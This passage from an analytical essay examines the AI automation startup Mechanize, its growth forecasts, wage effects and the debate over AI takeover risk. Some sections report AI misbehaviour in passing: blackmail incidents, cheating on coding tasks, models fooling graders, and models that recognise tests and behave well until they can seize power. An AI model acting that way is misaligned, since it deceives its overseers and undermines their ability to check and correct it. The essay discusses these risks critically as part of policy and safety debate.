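- **Slow automation.** If the hardest jobs took 80 years longer than the easiest, growth would never look explosive. They thought 30 to 40 years was about the longest plausible gap.
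- **Unreliable AI.** Companies might keep people in charge of important decisions because they couldn't trust the systems.
- **Bad statistics.** Official figures might miss much of the growth.

If each of the five obstacles had an independent one-in-five chance of blocking explosive growth, the chance of avoiding all five would be only about one in three. Erdil and Besiroglu thought the obstacles would tend to occur together or not at all, which makes avoiding all five more likely. They concluded that, given AI able to do nearly all work, explosive growth this century was about as likely as not. This conclusion is much more cautious than the launch statement, which called explosive growth the "likely" result of automating labour completely.

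The economists Jones and Tonetti reached a much more modest forecast using similar theory. In their model, growth accelerates over the next 75 years, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher by 2060. Machines improve quickly, but people improve slowly, so the tasks people still do limit overall growth. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on how many tasks stay with people, and for how long. Erdil and Besiroglu replied to this kind of objection that the last tasks to be automated are the most valuable, because automating them removes the final bottleneck, but that gain comes only if those tasks are in fact automated.

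A month before Mechanize's launch, Epoch released GATE, a simulation in which investment buys computing power, computing power automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported that growth could exceed 20% a year once AI had automated only 30% of tasks, although growth above 30% required automating roughly 50% to 70% of them. They then changed the model so that investors were uncertain, AI developers received less of the benefit from their research, and displaced workers could not move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12% when 40% of tasks were automated.

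GATE therefore adds some evidence that bottlenecks don't easily defeat the growth argument. Its numbers aren't forecasts, and some are plainly wrong. The default settings give 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely, and an ideal AI investment of $25 trillion for 2025 alone. Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE* (2025), advised readers to treat the results as qualitative and noted that the model lets AI replace people in every task without robots. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), also notes that the model has no limit on training data. That omission matters for Mechanize in particular because a shortage of the right data is the whole reason the founders gave for starting the company.

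### Who would get the money

The technical paper also says that GATE cannot model wages, so it cannot show who would gain. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Barnett argued that full automation might leave people unable to earn enough to live on. The last row of the table shows how this could start. If the number of AI workers grows tenfold before capital grows, output rises fivefold but pay per worker halves. Better technology or faster investment could raise pay again, but no employer would pay a person more than an equally good AI costs, and that cost could keep falling.

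The founders argue that people don't have to live on wages. Besiroglu has pointed to rents, dividends and government benefits as other sources of income, according to BestHub's *Mechanize*, and The Decoder reports that the founders support ideas such as a universal basic income. If automation raised output enough, a small share of it could replace wages. In an economy that produces 100 today, workers earn about 70. If output grew tenfold and all of it went to the owners of machines and AI, transferring 7% of it would replace everything workers used to earn. People with no assets would depend entirely on that transfer.

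Kevin Roose of the New York Times interviewed the founders for a June 2025 article, which The Star also ran as *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025). Besiroglu told him they wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible". Barnett said that if society became much wealthier, this "just outweighs the downsides of people losing their jobs". Roose found the pitch "strangely devoid of empathy" and noted that the company had no new proposals for a safety net or retraining, as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'*.

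Barnett's answer is about society's total wealth, which can grow greatly while the people who lost their jobs become poorer, unless someone pays them. A startup can't promise that a government will do so. The Algorithmic Bridge was sympathetic to freeing people from miserable jobs, but approved only if the displaced workers ended up better off.

*Water Above the Ocean* takes the objection further. It also holds that technology largely determines history, and gives this as the reason to worry about AI. Governments now need their citizens' labour, and so have a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Once governments no longer need that labour, citizens would have to rely on "the kindness of rulers" or on whatever power they still had without doing valuable work.

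Pensioners are probably the best evidence for the founders' case, since millions of them live decently without working. But their countries depend on the labour of people who expect pensions of their own. A basic income for a whole population would not have the support of such workers, so the 7% transfer might never happen even if it were easily affordable. In their published answers on job loss, the founders write about how much wealth there would be, but much less about why those who control it would share it.

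### Is full automation inevitable?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued in *The future of AI is already written* that "the future course of civilization has already been fixed", at least to a first approximation. They wrote that physical limits and economic incentives lead people to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order. If the automation of all work is coming anyway, it may seem pointless to ask whether anyone should cause it.

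The founders relied first on examples of simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The founders added that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

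The founders also cited similarities between societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, cities laid out in grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. The founders compared humanity to a stream that flows to the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. They argued that the only choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

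Simultaneous inventions are good evidence that few inventors were indispensable. They are weaker evidence about whether a society can refuse a technology, because nobody was trying to stop Hall or Bell. By the same reasoning, if another company would soon have done Mechanize's work, the founders can bring full automation forward only a little, and they deserve less credit and blame for it.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago points out a flaw in the Aztec comparison. The founders list the wheel among the inventions that civilisations arrived at separately, but the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys and never used them for transport. A lack of draught animals doesn't fully explain this, since people can push handcarts. Drago adds that Europeans lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. *Human agency at stake* describes a related reply by its author's colleague Ilija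 Lichkovski, who argues that physical constraints can be compatible with historical accidents and that technological paths diverge.

The founders can accept much of this, because their firmest claim is only that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers a quick, overwhelming economic or military advantage. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas did much the same job, whereas nuclear weapons had no substitute and spread despite treaties. They concede that human cloning is a real exception, but say that its benefits would take decades to appear and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

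Drago considers this unfalsifiable, since anyone can say afterwards that a technology wasn't decisive if people did without it. That seems a little harsh, because one could judge the advantage beforehand. Nuclear weapons would then be a fair test, and the result is mixed, since only nine countries have them although many more could have built them. Two of the founders, Erdil and Besiroglu, were less certain in 2023. They thought regulation was unlikely to block AI-driven growth but did not rule it out, especially if visible failures of AI systems scared people into action.

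Even if full automation is inevitable, society can still choose how to get there. Drago's main example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years while it was too expensive to compete with fossil fuels. He wants a similar effort for AI that makes people more productive, starting soon, while ordinary people still have wages to spend on it. The founders answer that any tool that needs a person is limited by the number of people. A better vacuum cleaner still needs someone to push it, whereas a manufacturer could send a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. This is a strong reason to expect machines to eventually outcompete people at work where customers care only about the result, but it is little help in estimating how long the human-assisted stage could last.

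The founders want to hasten automation partly because new medical cures could greatly extend the lives of people now living, so they can't consistently treat a delay of a few decades as trivial. But such a delay might also give governments time to arrange an income for everyone.

Even if full automation is inevitable, it doesn't follow that hastening it is good. The founders argue for that separately, saying that the gains, including material abundance, cures and an end to chronic pain, would probably far exceed the costs. In this short part of the essay, they describe the gains at some length but don't estimate the costs or explain who would bear them. Drago also accuses the founders of inconsistency, arguing that people who believed their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to recruit for it. This is his weakest point, since the founders recruit to speed up automation.

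## Whether Mechanize makes AI more dangerous

Speeding up automation is more dangerous if AI could soon outgrow human control. At least two of Mechanize's founders expected that to take a long time when they launched the company. All three founders also doubted that powerful AI would turn on people.

### When the founders expect full automation

In an April 2025 interview with Patel, one of the company's investors, Erdil said that an AI able to do everything a remote worker does might arrive around 2045. Besiroglu expected it about five years sooner. Barnett's date is less clear. He and Erdil had debated the question on Epoch's podcast that March, in *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* (2025), and Barnett probably expected it sooner, given how late Erdil's date was. None of the three seems to have published a revised date since.

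Besiroglu said that the computing used to train the largest models had grown by nine or ten factors of ten over the past decade, and that AI had gained a major new ability about once every three. It first learned to play complex games, then to use language, then to reason about mathematics and code. It still lacked other abilities, such as staying on course through very long tasks. Besiroglu thought there was room for only three or four more factors of ten before data centres and power plants took a sizeable share of the world's output, which at the old rate would yield about one more major ability. Patel objected that recent advances had needed little extra computing, since turning a language model into a good chatbot took only about 1% more. Besiroglu replied that such steps seem easy only because they build on years of earlier work.

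Neither Erdil nor Besiroglu expected an early intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that it soon far exceeds people. AI research needs computing power to run experiments, and Erdil said it also involves vague instructions and huge codebases, unlike the neat problems in tests. Patel cited a survey in which AI researchers said they would still make a third of their usual progress with a thirtieth of their computing power. By that estimate, researchers who worked 30 times as fast on the same computers would make about ten times the usual progress. Erdil answered that one researcher who loses computing power still benefits from the discoveries of others who have it, and that nobody has tried the experiment on a whole industry.

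Besiroglu agreed that the data was poor. He also conceded that if human-level AI did arrive in 2027, the odds of an explosion driven by software alone would be "quite high", because AI could only have come so early through rapid software progress.

### Why they doubt an AI takeover

In a forum comment, Barnett put the chance of AI doom this century at less than 20% if there is no global pause in development. He contrasted this with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where several people seemed to put it above 80%. But "less than 20%" covers a wide range, including a one-in-ten chance, which would be a strong reason for caution even for someone who finds MIRI's arguments poor.

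Erdil and Besiroglu expected AI to become much more powerful than people and to control a growing share of the world's resources, but not to seize the rest by force. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the interview with some hostility, reports that they compared a takeover to the United States invading Guatemala or Sentinel Island, home to an isolated tribe. It would gain little from either invasion. Erdil also said, of the idea that superintelligent AI would become misaligned, "I just don't see the evidence for that."

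Mowshowitz asked why AIs that ran the economy wouldn't take the remaining resources too, and why they would maintain the things people need to survive. The comparison to the island isn't very reassuring either. Outsiders leave the island alone partly because it has little they want, and peoples with more valuable land have often lost it.

According to Mowshowitz, the two were unsure whether faster AI made a good outcome more likely. They suggested giving more weight to people alive today, some of whom will die with each year of delay, and less to a distant future that nobody can predict or steer. Someone who cares more about future generations could therefore accept most of what they said about AI and still oppose Mechanize.

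### The essay against "stories of doom"

The founders made their fullest case in November 2025 in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training methods like today's will produce AIs with alien preferences, and that once these AIs are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing their own aims.

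The founders complained that the book offers parables instead of evidence. Its online appendix lists six kinds of incident, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks, and antisemitic outbursts by xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler". The founders answered that these behaviours are rare and human-like, so they count against the theory that AIs have alien drives. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, was not much reassured, because people with human drives have committed genocide. S.K. also pointed to GPT-4o's fixation on spirals, which is hard to call human. The founders are probably right that most of the incidents resemble human behaviour, but an AI doesn't need alien motives to be dangerous.

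Tristan Katz made a similar objection on the Effective Altruism Forum, discussing *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. He argued that any superintelligence, even a superintelligent human, would be disastrous if its aims differed at all from what people collectively want. He also thought the founders should have answered the best version of the argument for doom, not just the book's. Yarrow Bouchard, who called the essay "incredibly strong", agreed that refuting Yudkowsky and Soares would not refute everyone who worries about AI.

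The founders' main theoretical argument is that training an AI model is unlike evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two, arguing that nobody could easily have predicted that natural selection would produce creatures that enjoy ice cream. Barnett and colleagues replied that evolution can only change genes, which hold none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, while gradient descent, the procedure that trains a model, directly adjusts every connection in the network. They thought training was more like bringing up a child, since people raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will reliably condemn it too.

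A commenter called nonn answered that developers choose a fairly simple scoring rule and a standard way of updating the network and see what works, rather than using this access to set motives one by one. DNA also specifies how a brain learns, so the difference may be smaller than it looks. Mechanize's business suggests that both sides are partly right. Training on graded tasks makes models much better at what the grader rewards, but models also learn to fool graders in ways their makers didn't intend.

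The founders then questioned why people would get only one try at making superintelligence safe. They expected AI to pass through many intermediate levels of power, like that of Microsoft, which is too powerful to switch off easily but can't conquer the world. Developers could find and fix problems at each level, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. A commenter on LessWrong replied that the critical try comes when an AI first has a real option of disempowering everyone, however many weaker models came before it. S.K. added that models may recognise tests and behave well until they can succeed in taking power. The founders' argument is a good reply to the idea that there will be no warnings, because some badly behaved AIs would probably act too early, but it is weaker against an AI that waits.

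David Manheim and nonn also objected to the charge that the theory is unfalsifiable. They argued that a chain of reasoning can be good evidence, and that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until models are very capable. The founders had partly anticipated this by asking only for a theory that also makes testable predictions about weaker systems, not for an existing hostile superintelligence. They compared suspecting friendly chatbots to suspecting that a colleague's homemade cookies are poisoned. The comparison leaves out that developers train chatbots to seem friendly, which makes their friendliness less informative than a colleague's.

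Nick Laing said he found it hard to trust such arguments from people whose business is speeding up AI. Barnett acknowledged that he stood to profit far more from his views than Yudkowsky did, but said he had argued against AI pause proposals since at least 2023, long before he thought of starting a company. That makes it unlikely that he formed his opinions because of money, though money could still make him less willing to change them.

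### The objections to the company

Elmore's charge was about loyalty, but other critics argued that the company's plan was dangerous whoever carried it out. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, compared full automation "without having any sensible solution to gradual disempowerment" to building superintelligence with no plan for alignment. His point is that people could lose control even if every AI obeyed its owner, because companies and governments would no longer need people.

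Erdil answered in the Patel interview that wages would rise at first and later fall, by which time people could live on what they owned. Besiroglu noted that many Americans own homes and retirement accounts, which would gain value. Mowshowitz replied that property rights have never been secure over the long term. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum explained why they might become less secure: when people's labour is worthless but their land is not, taking the land is more profitable than trading with them. The founders are therefore assuming that people with no economic power would keep enough political power to protect their savings, which Kulveit doubts.

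Anthony Aguirre argued that automating most human labour would contribute directly to runaway AI progress, and called the two "inextricably linked". Mechanize's founders distinguish ordinary labour from AI research, but their choice of software engineering for their first product supports Aguirre's argument, because software engineering is a large part of AI research.

Richard Ngo called the launch announcement a pitch for one of the least specialised AI products he had ever heard of. An agent that could finish long assignments with no clear measure of success could do almost anything. Ngo expected this kind of autonomy to be the last part of general intelligence to arrive, so work on it would speed up the part that was holding AI back.

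He also found it jarring that people who had become known for measuring AI were now accelerating it. In December 2024 he had warned that publishing tests of dangerous abilities closely resembles what someone would do to speed up their development, because laboratories use tests to decide what to work on. His warning applies to many safety researchers as well as to Mechanize, whose environments are used for both testing and training.

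According to Mowshowitz, whether Mechanize makes AI more dangerous depends mostly on how soon superintelligence arrives. If it is decades away, automating practical work could bring large benefits before the danger arrives, and speeding it up might make sense. If superintelligence is near, that automation leaves less time to prepare, and a company would have to choose its tasks very carefully to bring forward the benefits without the danger.

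### The case for the company

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also studies AI risk, at first welcomed the launch. He wants AI developers to build specialised systems instead of a general superintelligence, and a company that automated particular kinds of labour looked to him like a step in that direction. Ngo replied that the skills in the announcement were not specialised at all. Mechanize has since concentrated on coding, which is narrower, but its founders hope that practice across thousands of environments will produce a system with general ability, the kind Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped to avoid.

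The investor Marcus Abramovitch said he was far less concerned about economically useful AI than about the "geniuses in a data center" that he thought the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were pushing for. He pointed out that most people on the forum used chatbots without considering them very dangerous, and that the founders, especially Barnett, had engaged seriously with the arguments about risk. Another commenter later asked whether Abramovitch still held this view now that Mechanize was selling RL environments, which could also help build the geniuses. The question is fair, because a laboratory can use a coding environment it buys to train a model for either purpose.

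Abramovitch's investment caused a smaller dispute in 2026, when the charitable funding platform Manifund presented its Falcon Fund. The description of his record said he had nudged Erdil to start Mechanize and offered the company its first investment. A commenter objected that this did not belong in an AI safety track record, since Mechanize wants to replace human labour and denies that misalignment is a concern. Abramovitch said he had not nudged Erdil, had invested because he expected a good return, and would have left the story out. He added that his money had only replaced part of another investor's, and that without the investment he would have given less to animal welfare, where he had donated about $450,000 in five months.

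Manifund's Austin Chen had wanted the story included. He said it showed Abramovitch's eye for talent, and that the main nudge had been to persuade the founders that a non-profit was the wrong structure. He also defended the company, saying that most businesses do good and that Mechanize seemed mainly to sell coding environments to Anthropic, whose tools he found useful. These are reasons to think well of Abramovitch as an investor and donor, but they do little to answer the commenter's complaint, which was about whether the investment made AI safer.

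### What happened to the forecasts in 2026

Events in 2026 can test the reasoning behind a forecast for the 2040s, although they cannot settle the forecast itself. Besiroglu told Patel that he would change his mind substantially if an AI could finish a newly released video game that had no tutorials online. He wanted to see AI complete long tasks in many settings, not just in particular software environments. He also said he would revise his view a good deal if OpenAI's revenue reached about $500 billion.

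Other forecasters mostly moved towards earlier dates. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked researchers who had published several forecasts, and found that everyone who revised theirs between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved slightly earlier again.

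In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an author at Redwood Research raised their estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. They did so in large part because of progress on large software tasks that are easy to check, the kind Mechanize's founders wanted to train AIs on. The author expected that by the end of 2026 AIs would succeed about half the time on such tasks that would take a person years.

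That is much faster than the trend Patel described to Erdil and Besiroglu in April 2025, when METR's measurements suggested AI could do month-long or year-long tasks by 2030. Erdil said then that models were not that good at coding in absolute terms, which now looks wrong for work that is easy to check. His reason has held up better. He argued that tests use compact problems with clear scores while real research doesn't, and the Redwood forecast covers only tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Such progress would also not meet Besiroglu's test, which required skill well beyond software.

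The new forecasts concern coding, research or most mental work, while Erdil's 2045 forecast was for AI that could do every task a remote worker does. If even one task took until then to automate, his date could be correct even though AI had transformed research long before. The date that matters for judging the danger is when AI can greatly speed up its own development, and fast progress in software makes the founders' relaxed view of that prospect harder to defend.

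### How much one supplier can change

Even if faster AI is dangerous, Mechanize may have little effect on the pace. The company had about 20 staff according to its *Senior Software Engineer* advertisement, and about 35 in August 2026 according to reports. If each engineer made one task a week, a team of that size would make at most 1,000 to 1,750 tasks a year. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At $2,000 to $20,000 a task, $1 billion would buy 50,000 to 500,000 tasks. Mechanize's whole output would be 0.2% to 3.5% of that, before counting what other laboratories buy or build for themselves.

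If Mechanize's tasks sped up all AI progress by 3% and nobody else would have supplied them, an ability that was ten years away would arrive about three and a half months early. The true effect is probably much smaller, since rivals sell similar tasks and AI labs also make their own.

Counting tasks could understate the company's influence if its tasks are unusually good or others copy its methods. The price Google was prepared to discuss suggests that it didn't think it could easily find the same skills elsewhere. The staff who have since moved to Google DeepMind, a leading laboratory, could also affect its models directly.

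### The alignment engineer

In 2026 Mechanize also began recruiting for work on safety. It advertised for a *Research Engineer, Alignment* to build tests of whether models "go off the rails", for example by flattering users, being dishonest or taking unsafe actions. The company offered $300,000 for the job in May and $500,000 by June, the latter well above what it offered software engineers. It doesn't appear to have published any results from this work or said whether it filled the post.

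The work fits the founders' belief that developers make AI safe by finding faults and fixing them. It also covers behaviour they accept as a real risk, and Mechanize is well placed to test for it because the company already builds realistic simulated workplaces for agents. But the tests could miss a model that recognises them and behaves well until it is deployed. Even a model that passed every test honestly could still do the jobs that now give people their bargaining power, which is Kulveit's worry.
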